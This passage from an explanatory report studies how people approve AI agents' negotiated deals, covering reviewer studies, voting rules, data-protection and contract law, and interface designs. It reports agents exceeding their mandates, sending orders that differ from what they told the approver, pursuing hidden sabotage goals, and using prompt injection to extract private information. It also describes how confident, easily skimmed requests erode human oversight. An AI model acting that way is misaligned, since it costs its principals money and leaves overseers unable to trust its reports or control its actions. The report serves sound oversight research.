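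Few studies have tested how well people review such work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on a system that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the log that the system had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. Ten of 12 completed attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong, even with a person supervising.

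The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said the system had approached the task reasonably. In the third study, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

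Other studies also suggest that reviewers overestimate how well their checks work. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who delegated fairly small tasks, so it offers little evidence about long chains.

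*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 50 hours of experiments in which a single scientist guided a team of agents that took measurements, analysed them and chose the next ones. Between 59% and 68% of error corrections involved more than one participant, human or AI. The scientist could question any agent directly, which an approver with only a summary can't do. But the project had no comparison group, so it can't show how much this access helped. A better test for deals would show approvers the same bad order after one agent and after four, and none of these studies did that.

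### What extra approvers add

A firm that doesn't want to rely on a single approver can require several. Under a *two-person rule*, two people must approve, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric systems. *Unanimity* gives every approver a veto, while a *majority* rule lets the others outvote one who objects. In *sequential sign-off*, each approver sees the deal only after the previous one has approved it.

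Suppose each approver independently rejects half of the bad deals and 10% of the good ones, and takes two hours on average to answer, like the manager in the earlier example. The last column gives the average time until a deal goes through if nobody rejects it.

| Rule | Bad deals stopped | Good deals stopped | Time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 50% | 10% | 2.0 hours |
| Two-person rule | 75% | 19% | 3.0 hours |
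| Three, unanimous, asked together | 87.5% | 27% | 3.7 hours |
| Three, one after another | 87.5% | 27% | 6.0 hours |
| Majority of three | 50% | 3% | 1.7 hours |

Unanimity stops the most bad deals because one goes through only if all three approvers miss the problem, which happens 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the time. It also rejects the most good deals. If 10 in 1,000 deals are bad, unanimity catches about four more bad deals than a single approver does but rejects about 170 more good ones. If a good deal is worth $200, each additional bad deal caught would have to save the firm about $9,000 to make up for the good deals lost.

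Requiring a majority to approve is fast and rarely blocks a good deal, but it stops more bad deals than a single approver would only if each approver catches more than half of them. If approvers were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, requiring a majority of three would stop only about 5% of bad deals, while requiring all three to approve would stop about 36%.

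All these figures depend on the approvers making independent mistakes. If all three miss the same bad deals, requiring unanimity stops 50% of bad deals, the same as one approver. This could easily happen if they read the same summary. If half of the bad deals contain a problem that the summary omits, such as an automatic renewal, extra readers won't find it. Using AI reviewers may not solve this either. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time.

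Sequential sign-off creates another dependence, because later approvers know that somebody has already said yes. If that makes the second and third approvers half as likely as the first to reject a bad deal, the three together stop 72% of bad deals instead of 87.5%. For groups of agents, Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the other members' answers from each agent until it has given its own, which seems sensible for people too.

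Even approvers who can't see each other's answers may rely on each other. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to do less when others share the same duty. This is partly rational, because each person's careful reading achieves less when others are also checking. One careful approver stops half of all bad deals, but adding a third when approval must be unanimous raises the share stopped only from 75% to 87.5%. If sharing the job lowered each person's catch rate from 50% to below 21%, three approvers would stop fewer bad deals than one careful person. No one seems to have measured how far the rate falls when people approve agents' deals together.

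The firm could give each approver a separate question, so that one checks the price and another checks the warehouse. Each would then be clearly responsible for one part of the deal, and they would look at different evidence. But each part would again have only one reviewer, so the firm would lose the protection of a second review.

Unanimity also lets one person block every deal, which they might do because they are blamed for bad deals and get no credit for good ones. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) studied a less strict rule using five language-model agents, one of which had the hidden goal of making the talks fail. A deal needed four of the five votes, so the saboteur could block it only by persuading at least one other party to reject it. One model reached agreement in 99.5% of games, but it had a 67.8% rate of invalid agreements, in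 which a party accepted less than its own fallback was worth. Requiring fewer votes is therefore useful only if the voters can tell which deals to refuse.

### When agents belong to the deciding group

Agents can also join the group that makes the decision. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Tsinghua University in which 127 people took part in mixed groups of humans and AI agents. Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds. In every round, the computer paired members at random, and both partners wrote a sentence describing the same abstract figure. The more similar their sentences, the more they earned. They then saw each other's sentence but were not told whether their partner was human.

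Chen and colleagues varied the share of agents in the group. They measured consensus by how similar the members' final descriptions were, with 1 meaning identical.

| Agents in the group | Humans | Consensus | Who moved more toward the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 0.75 | Agents (not significant) |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.53 | Humans |
| 50% | 12 | 0.59 | Humans |
| 75% | 6 | 0.73 | Humans |

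Having a few agents in the group slightly strengthened agreement on descriptions that came from the humans. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, it had trouble agreeing. At 75% agents, it agreed again, but on descriptions that came from the agents. The human-led group used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the agent-led group used "triangle" and "square".

The agents had this influence without any special role. They ran on the same model, so their descriptions were already similar in the first round, and they revised their descriptions less than people did. Chen and colleagues tested how much this resistance to change mattered in groups where one-third of the members were agents. When they told the agents to keep their own wording, consensus fell by another 9.6%, but the agents had more influence on the ideas behind the final descriptions. When they told the agents to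 adapt to their partners, that influence shrank and consensus didn't change significantly.

The experiment is weaker evidence about decisions than the total of 127 people suggests. Only 79 of them were in the groups that compared different shares of agents, with one group for each share. The rest were in groups that tested changes to the agents. The group with 75% agents had six humans. The game also paid people only for matching their partners. A human among 18 agents met an agent in most rounds, so copying the agents' style made financial sense. Unlike these players, the purchasing manager has a reason to resist the agents' influence, because every unit above 100 costs her firm $10 a month.

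Whether a human vote still matters in such a group depends first on the voting rule. Suppose a purchasing committee has three humans and two copies of the same agent, and the majority decides. If the copies always vote together, they need only one human vote to win. If each human is equally likely to vote either way, the agents win in seven out of eight cases. Also requiring a majority of the humans would prevent the agents from passing a deal with only one human's support.

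A human veto would prevent it too, but the discussion may have settled on 120 units by the time the manager uses her veto. She then faces the choice Romer and Rosenthal described, between the proposal and the fallback of 60, even though no single member chose the proposal. If the discussion has also convinced her that 120 is the right number, she won't want to veto it.

In a questionnaire after Chen and colleagues' experiment, players in the group with 75% agents agreed less with their group's final description than players in the group with 12.5% agents did, even though they had been using similar words themselves. There were few players, so this is only a hint that a private human vote could reveal doubts that a group's apparent consensus hides.

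## Whom the law treats as the decision-maker

A manager who approves an order without reading it has hardly decided anything, but her firm will usually have to pay for the goods. Her approval can be worthless as human oversight under data-protection and AI law, which are concerned with whether a human really took part in a decision, chiefly to protect the person it affects. It can still create a valid contract, because contract and agency law determine whom a deal binds, chiefly to protect people who rely on it.

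### Whether a human really took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes about people. CJEU (2023), the judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case, sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises it, or she explicitly consents. When the company relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the result.

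The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having a human approve whatever the software produces. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, relied on a similar division of labor. It supplies its business partners with scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. After a lender turned down a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its partners made the actual decisions.

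The court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The judges also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

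This is close to a legal version of Aghion and Tirole's real authority, because the court considered more than the bank's formal right to decide. But the judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". It also relies on how often banks followed the score. Like an approval rate, that frequency doesn't show whether a loan officer checks every file or none.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in three linked judgments in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one judgment, describes how Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them significant income. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and the lower court accepted this. According to Turner (2023), a barrister who assisted the drivers, the appeal court found the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal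 rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold information that explained the decisions. In the case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, drivers asked about their fraud scores, their earning profiles and how the company allocated rides. The court treated several such processes as automated decisions.

BDK Advokati, a law firm, concludes from the Uber ruling that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The ruling depended on the evidence, so a company that can show what its reviewers looked at and how often they changed the outcome would have a better case.

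The UK has since written a similar test into its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The Act lets ministers add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, had already advised in its guidance on AI that reviewers must not routinely apply recommendations and must have the authority and competence to go against them. The Act also now lets companies make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

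An approver's authority and competence are easier to document than their attention. The professional testers in Anthropic's experiment presumably had authority and competence, but they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of a system instead of the individual decision. Providers of *high-risk* systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest because people who know about automation bias can still give in to it, and the article sets no minimum for how many bad outputs they must catch. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces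 or other biometric features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers have a reason to launch early, because if a type and model of system is already on the EU market by the relevant date, they can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

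Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published voluntary guidance for AI agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking regularly that this oversight still works.

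### Which deals these rules could reach

The order for components is a deal between two companies about goods, whereas a salary negotiation directly affects a person.

| | The manager's order for components | An agent negotiating pay with a job candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, unless the supplier is an individual and the effect on that person is significant | Yes, if the agent alone makes a significant decision about the candidate |
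| UK Act of 2025 | As under the GDPR | Yes, if no human is meaningfully involved in such a decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | Probably, from December 2027, if the system evaluates candidates or helps decide their terms |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, as voluntary advice | Yes, as voluntary advice |

In Zhao and Li's hiring example, a developer asks for more than the manager has authorised. If the agent ended the talks by itself, its refusal could fall under Article 22, since the GDPR's examples include recruitment without human intervention. If the agent only recommended ending them and the manager always agreed, the candidate could cite SCHUFA and argue that the recommendation was the decision. However, that ruling dealt with a score passed between two companies, one of which couldn't explain it. When the employer runs the agent itself, a court might find it simpler to examine whether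 the manager's review was more than symbolic, as in the Uber case.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a consumer little protection against an AI assistant that she chose and instructed to buy her a car. She might be able to invoke the article against a dealer whose agent refuses her credit.

The supplier's agent could therefore negotiate the entire component order, and the manager's agent could accept it, without either firm violating Article 22 or, once it applies, Article 14. In ordinary purchases between companies, the manager's approval is mostly her firm's choice, and contract law determines its legal consequences.

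### Authority to make a deal

In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that can act for a principal. The purchasing manager is an agent in this sense, because she acts for her firm, but her software is not. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts can still apply agency doctrines to software by analogy.

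An agent has *actual authority* to do whatever it reasonably believes it may do, based on the principal's words or conduct. The manager's mandate gives her software something equivalent for orders from 90 to 110 units. A signed AP2 mandate would be good evidence of such authority.

*Apparent authority* depends on what the other side could reasonably believe because of the principal's words or conduct. If the firm has paid for every order that its software confirmed and has never mentioned a limit, the supplier may reasonably assume that the software can confirm 140 units. A human purchasing agent can't normally create this authority just by claiming that his boss has agreed. This is less clear for software. If its messages count as the firm's own, a false message that the manager has approved 140 units may also count as the firm's.

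*Ratification* means that the principal accepts an unauthorised deal afterwards. The firm can ratify expressly, or by conduct such as keeping and using the goods. It must accept or reject the whole transaction, so the manager can legally veto the unauthorised order but can't amend it, for example by ratifying only 100 of the 140 units.

Laws on electronic contracts reach similar results more directly. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, provides in section 14 that the parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes a system's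 action to the person who uses the system to perform it, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure for attributing actions.

UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its official guide that Article 5 deliberately avoids the word "decision" because it could suggest that the software has a will of its own. Under the Model Law, even a complete agreement between two agents is only the output of tools, whereas in SCHUFA a score alone could be a decision. In both cases, the company that uses the software is responsible for it. A Canadian tribunal also held the company responsible in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), rejecting the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares.

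A firm can still make human approval a legal condition. If its contract with the supplier provides that no order above 110 units is valid without the manager's approval, Article 5 doesn't override that clause. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for automated deals (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted.

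### An order for 140 units without approval

Suppose the manager's agent confirms 140 units without asking her. If the supplier did not know about the limit, the firm will probably have to take them. The order leaves the firm at least $300 a month worse off than any order within the mandate.

Under the Model Law, the firm can't avoid Article 7 just because the order was unexpected. Its best argument would come from Article 8, which a country may leave out. Under Article 8, the supplier can't rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected its agent to confirm 140 and the supplier knew or should have known that the firm didn't expect it.

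The supplier's knowledge would be hard to establish, because 140 units is a plausible order after an opening offer of 150. An order for 14,000 would be different, since any supplier would suspect an error. It could also be hard to show that the firm did not expect the order. According to the guide, the drafters discussed unexpected actions as ones where the party would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The order for 140 units fits that description poorly, because the manager would have approved it if the only alternative had been 60. A firm's claim that it did not expect such an action also becomes less convincing as more people learn that language models sometimes exceed their instructions.

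The result changes if the firm tells the supplier about the limit. If the supplier's agent has checked a signed limit of 110 units, the supplier can hardly argue that it believed an order for 140 was genuine. Disclosing the limit, which gives the firm a bargaining advantage in Schelling's theory, therefore also protects it legally. The protection may weaken if the firm regularly honours orders above its stated limit.

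Proving what a company "knew" is harder when software acts for both sides. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after automated systems had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The trading platform cancelled the trades and argued that they were a mistake. The majority considered what the programmer of the winning system knew when he wrote it. They found that he hadn't known other traders would be acting under a mistake, and ruled against the platform. This approach suits software that always follows its written rules, but is less helpful for a language model, whose developer can't foresee each deal it will accept. UNCITRAL's drafters considered a rule for determining a party's state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to judges.

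The firm may also have a claim against the company that sold it the agent. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, but the vendor's terms of service may limit them.

### An approval given without reading

If the manager approves the order for 140 units without reading the request, her firm's position is weaker still, because she has authorised the order and the supplier can rely on that. Her job gives her apparent authority, so an internal rule that managers must read every request makes no difference to a supplier who doesn't know she broke it.

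Contract law generally goes by what a buyer's approval communicated to the supplier, so people who sign a document unread are usually bound by it. Exceptions include cases where the supplier misrepresented the terms or knew that the buyer was mistaken. A false summary from the buyer's own AI agent is a much weaker defence, because the supplier sees only the order. If the agent told her that the order was for 120 units and then sent an order for 140, the supplier saw only the 140.

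| What happens | Is the firm likely to be bound? |
|---|---|
| The agent confirms 140, and the supplier doesn't know about the limit | Yes |
| The agent confirms 140, and the supplier knows that orders above 110 need approval | No, unless the firm ratifies the order |
| The manager approves 140 without reading | Yes |
| The manager approves 120, but her agent sends 140 | Yes, unless the supplier knew or should have known of the error |

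These are likely outcomes, and the details differ between countries.

An unread approval may have less legal effect if it comes after the agent has made an unauthorised deal. Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies a deal without knowing the material facts isn't bound unless she was aware that she lacked them. If the agent's message left out a three-year commitment and the manager had no reason to suspect one, her approval might not ratify the deal. If the message mentioned the commitment and she knowingly approved without reading it, she took the risk. Her ignorance matters only if the agent also lacked apparent authority, because otherwise the firm was bound before she clicked.

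The law treats a wrong click differently from a failure to read. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets an individual undo an error made in dealing with the other side's software if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must also report the error promptly and not have benefited from the deal. An error on her own agent's approval screen probably doesn't qualify, and an "Are you sure?" page can remove the defence.

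Consumers often have more protection. In the EU, someone who buys online can usually withdraw from the deal within 14 days without giving a reason. The purchasing manager has no general right to do this and would have to negotiate a cancellation clause.

### Blame for the approver

The contract binds the firm, not the manager personally, but her name is on the approval and the firm may blame her for the loss. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people can take the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

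One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, after which much of the blame fell on the control-room operators. A light on their panel had suggested that a relief valve was closed when it was stuck open. The manager is in a similar position if her agent tells her that the supplier refused to go below 120 units and she has no way to check. An approval step could then benefit the vendor more than her firm, because the vendor can point out that a human agreed.

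The argument for holding a named person accountable is that without one, the purchasing department can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the instructions, and nobody has much reason to prevent the next bad order. A manager who knows she will have to explain an order may well read it more carefully. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Singapore's framework also calls for humans to be accountable.

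This is a good argument for naming a person, but it doesn't show that the person should be the approver. The supplier doesn't need her name to get paid, since the firm is liable either way. Within the firm, it is fair to blame her for approving 170 units if that number was clearly shown on her screen. If the problem was a renewal clause in an attachment that wouldn't open, the responsibility belongs to whoever designed or bought a system that sent approval requests without showing the terms. The firm could name that person too, which would give someone with the power to fix the requests a reason to do it.

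### Anthropic's consultation of law firms

Human representatives have long worked under rules about when they must consult their clients, and Anthropic has reportedly asked law firms how such rules might apply to AI agents. The Financial Times reported this in October 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026), the company wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. It has considered having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, adds that Anthropic is studying "negotiation norms" between models and how often an agent should check with its user.

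Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who receives a settlement offer must promptly tell the client, unless the client has already said which offers are acceptable or has authorised the lawyer to decide. This is much like the manager's mandate combined with escalation. The rules also forbid lawyers to lie to the other side about material facts, but what a client would accept usually doesn't count as a material fact. So a lawyer could probably understate how many units the manager would take, but could not invent a rival supplier.

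Anthropic is also weighing how suspicious an agent should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". There is some reason for suspicion. Colliander describes more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School. In these, one agent tried to extract private information from another by *prompt injection*, text meant to make a model follow someone else's instructions. If the supplier's staff used prompt injection to get an order for 140 units, Article 8 of the Model Law would give the manager's firm a strong argument. If the supplier's agent did it without anyone at the supplier knowing, the firm would have to persuade a court that the supplier should have known.

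A signed document would help prove what the user authorised, but it wouldn't show that the agent represented her well. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers cite the rules for US stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. A similar duty would help the purchasing manager more than a record of her consent. An agent that brought her 140 units when it could have got 100 would have failed in that duty even if she approved the order. Since software can't pay damages, the duty would have to fall on the vendor or whoever runs the agent.

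The researchers also suggest certifying agents and testing whether an agent has understood its client. Their own experiment, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), shows why such a test could be useful. Employees at six offices each chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and agents then traded books for them. Agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their users 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users. According to Colliander, agents told to be ruthless did only 0.02 better, on a scale from 0 to 1, than agents told also to ensure that everyone got a book they liked. In this market at least, a duty to treat the other side fairly would have left users only slightly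 worse off.

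## Ways to give the approver a real choice

A manager who knows that her firm must pay for every order she approves has a reason to read the requests, but knowing this doesn't help her judge them. Designers have proposed changing when she decides, what a request contains and which answers she can give. Some would also take certain decisions away from her. Researchers have tested few of these proposals on deals, so much of the evidence again comes from programming and everyday computer tasks.

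### Approving plans and limits instead of single actions

One remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval earlier and less often. Before the bargaining starts, the manager could approve a plan, such as opening at 75 units and stopping at 130, and leave the individual messages to her agent. People seem to judge plans more critically than single actions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts.

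People asked to approve an agent's plan don't always read it carefully. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with 10 software practitioners who use coding agents. Six skimmed plans, capped the time they spent on them or simply passed through the review, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Even careful reading isn't always enough. One practitioner's plan was impossible because of a network restriction documented only in another team's wiki.

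Felder and colleagues then built a tool that sets out a plan's assumptions and lets a developer challenge them, edit individual steps or add tests that the result must pass. Sixteen developers tried it alongside the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. They took longer over their reviews with the new tool but felt more in control, though that feeling doesn't show that they caught more bad plans.

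The agent may also depart from the plan. In an analysis of 16,991 runs, cited by Felder and colleagues, programming agents often departed from their plans and did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Some departures are necessary in a negotiation because nobody can foresee the supplier's answers. The manager would still need software to check each offer against the limits in her plan.

Limits are easier to enforce, but only if people are willing to set them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action, and another decided only on those an AI model had flagged. The third group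 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The group with these standing rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided on everything. The people with standing rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Where they had chosen "allow" or "never", the rules blocked 31 of 46. The groups weren't fully randomised, because Yan recruited some of the people with standing rules later.

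A limit therefore saves the manager's attention only if it lets the agent accept or refuse an order without asking her. Her mandate already lets the agent confirm orders from 90 to 110 units. If she also told it to refuse anything below 60 or above 140, only orders of 60 to 89 or 111 to 140 units would reach her. She would have to keep these figures up to date. Anthropic describes similar work for programmers who confine a coding agent, who have to configure each new capability.

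### Menus and the right to amend

Even a well-informed approver can do badly if she has to choose between one proposal and the fallback, as the agenda-setter model shows. Her agent could instead bring her several deals that the supplier has already accepted, along with the fallback. For example, if the supplier would take either 120 units, or 100 units plus a flat fee of $100 a month, the agent could show her both deals.

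| Option | Gain for the manager's firm | Gain for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present 60 units | $0 | $0 |
| 120 units | $200 | $300 |
| 100 units and a $100 fee | $300 | $300 |

The last option gives the manager's firm $100 more and costs the supplier nothing. If her agent brought her only the order for 120, she would probably never learn about it.

A supplier that is unsure what the approver wants may offer such a menu itself. Kartik and colleagues also show that, under reasonable conditions, offering a menu leaves both sides better off than making a single proposal, and that a proposer who dislikes risk offers a wider range of options. If the supplier expects the approver to accept anything, she will have to get her menu from her own agent.

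Whoever writes the menu can also fill it with poor options. If the manager's stated target is 100 units, a choice of 120, 130 or 140 still leads her to 120. She could require her agent to include the best deal it can get at 100, though the agent would have to bargain more and she would have more to read. The case for menus so far rests on theory rather than on tests with busy approvers.

A right to amend lets the approver add a missing option herself. Several large agent platforms now offer more than a choice to approve or reject. LangChain's software lets a person approve, edit or reject an action. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can prompt for a simple confirmation or return control to the person, who can change the details or add information. OpenAI's Operator was built to prompt for confirmation before consequential actions, require the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as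 email, and decline some high-risk tasks.

Amendments don't always improve a deal. Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter" for the weaker results in their chip game. They also cite research in which people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its output, even when their changes made the results worse.

The manager also needs the supplier's consent to any change. If she counters the offer of 120 with 100 and the supplier breaks off the talks, her firm loses the $200 it would have gained. If the supplier agrees, the firm gains $400. Asking for 100 is worth the risk only if she thinks the supplier is more likely than not to accept. If the offer of 120 stays open while she asks, she loses nothing by trying, so the request for approval should show whether the offer will stay open.

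### Evidence that the agent didn't write

An approver who knows only what her agent tells her can't catch the agent's mistakes. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested approval requests built from the records of separate monitoring software.

In the main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. The new interface shows a quote of the user's original restriction, the exact action, and a statement that the file contains material from the raw rows. The user can open the recorded steps that support that statement.

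Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them bad, using one of four interfaces. The gap in the table is again the difference between the two rejection rates.

| What the request showed | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Gap | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 37 points | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 57% | 10% | 47 points | 23 seconds |
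| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 55 points | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 62 points | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the uncertainty range for its benefit over the plain log included zero. The arrangement made no difference when the violation depended on several linked steps, as each group approved 7 of 30 bad requests.

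The better interfaces took twice as long, and participants found them much more demanding than the short description. A manager would also see far fewer bad requests than these volunteers did, which might make her less alert. And the volunteers saw only correct statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software separately, it missed about 11% of 120 violations, and an approver would get no warning of those.

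For the order of 120 units, such software could show the manager her own target of 100, the stock figures straight from the warehouse system, and the supplier's actual messages. If her agent reported that the supplier had refused to go below 120, she could check the messages for that refusal. But she couldn't learn from any log what the supplier would have accepted if her agent had pushed harder.

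### Keeping approvers able to judge

Better evidence helps little if the approver no longer knows the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents, as currently designed, erode the skills needed for oversight. It is a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

Some argue that agents produce more material than people can read, so users approve it quickly. Users also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the term "irony of automation" for a similar problem, in which operators become less prepared for the rare cases that need their intervention as a system does more by itself.

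Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success and use them to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favor confident, easily skimmed requests, which make careless approval even more likely. This could happen without any developer intending it.

They recommend that developers add friction at important moments, for instance by asking the approver what assumption her decision rests on. They also recommend that organisations monitor how well oversight is working. The table lists the signals they suggest monitoring, with an innocent explanation for each.

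| What to track | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | It falls while the approval rate stays the same, or doesn't rise for complicated cases | The requests have become easier to read |
| Overrides | The approver disagrees with the agent less and less | The agent has improved |
| Requests for evidence | She asks no more questions when more is at stake | The request already contains the evidence |
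| The agent's writing style | It becomes more confident or easier to skim as she tires | The later cases are simpler |

Because of these innocent explanations, a firm also needs a more direct test. It can plant known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call *canaries*, and give approvers who miss them a break, other work or retraining. For example, the firm might send the manager an erroneous order for 170 units and have software cancel it if she approves it.

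Planted errors measure attention well, as Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command showed, but assessing one person takes many of them. If the manager caught 30 of 100, her true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 40%. At 10 requests a day, with one planted order in every 50 requests, reaching 100 would take about two years. A firm could get results sooner by pooling those of all its approvers. The firm would also have to invent bad deals that look plausible, which is harder than writing an obviously dangerous command.

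The other organisational measures are more familiar. Approvers should take breaks, rotate between tasks, share long-running cases with colleagues and regularly do the work without AI. For example, the purchasing manager might work out one order in ten herself from the stock figures, to stay familiar with how many units the production line needs. Approvers also need expertise in the subject, and they shouldn't benefit personally from an approval or have productivity targets that penalise them for reading carefully.

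Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring approvers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge their performance. Approvers can also game the measures, for example by leaving a request open for a minute before approving it. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It replies that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to keep up. It also argues that better explanations probably won't be enough, since a tired user may not read them and may trust the agent more just because they are there. These replies are reasonable, but the evidence that agents erode skill is still thin. It comes partly from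 programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

### First opinions and second advisers

To protect against automation bias, software can prompt the approver to enter her own answer before it shows her the recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues say this prevents anchoring, the pull of the first number a person sees, and leaves a record for later audits. The manager would enter 100, then see the recommended 120, and have to decide whether anything justifies the extra 20 units. This takes her a few seconds for a part she knows well, but for an unfamiliar purchase, her first figure may be a guess that she then defends. If her mandate already includes a target, the software can display that instead.

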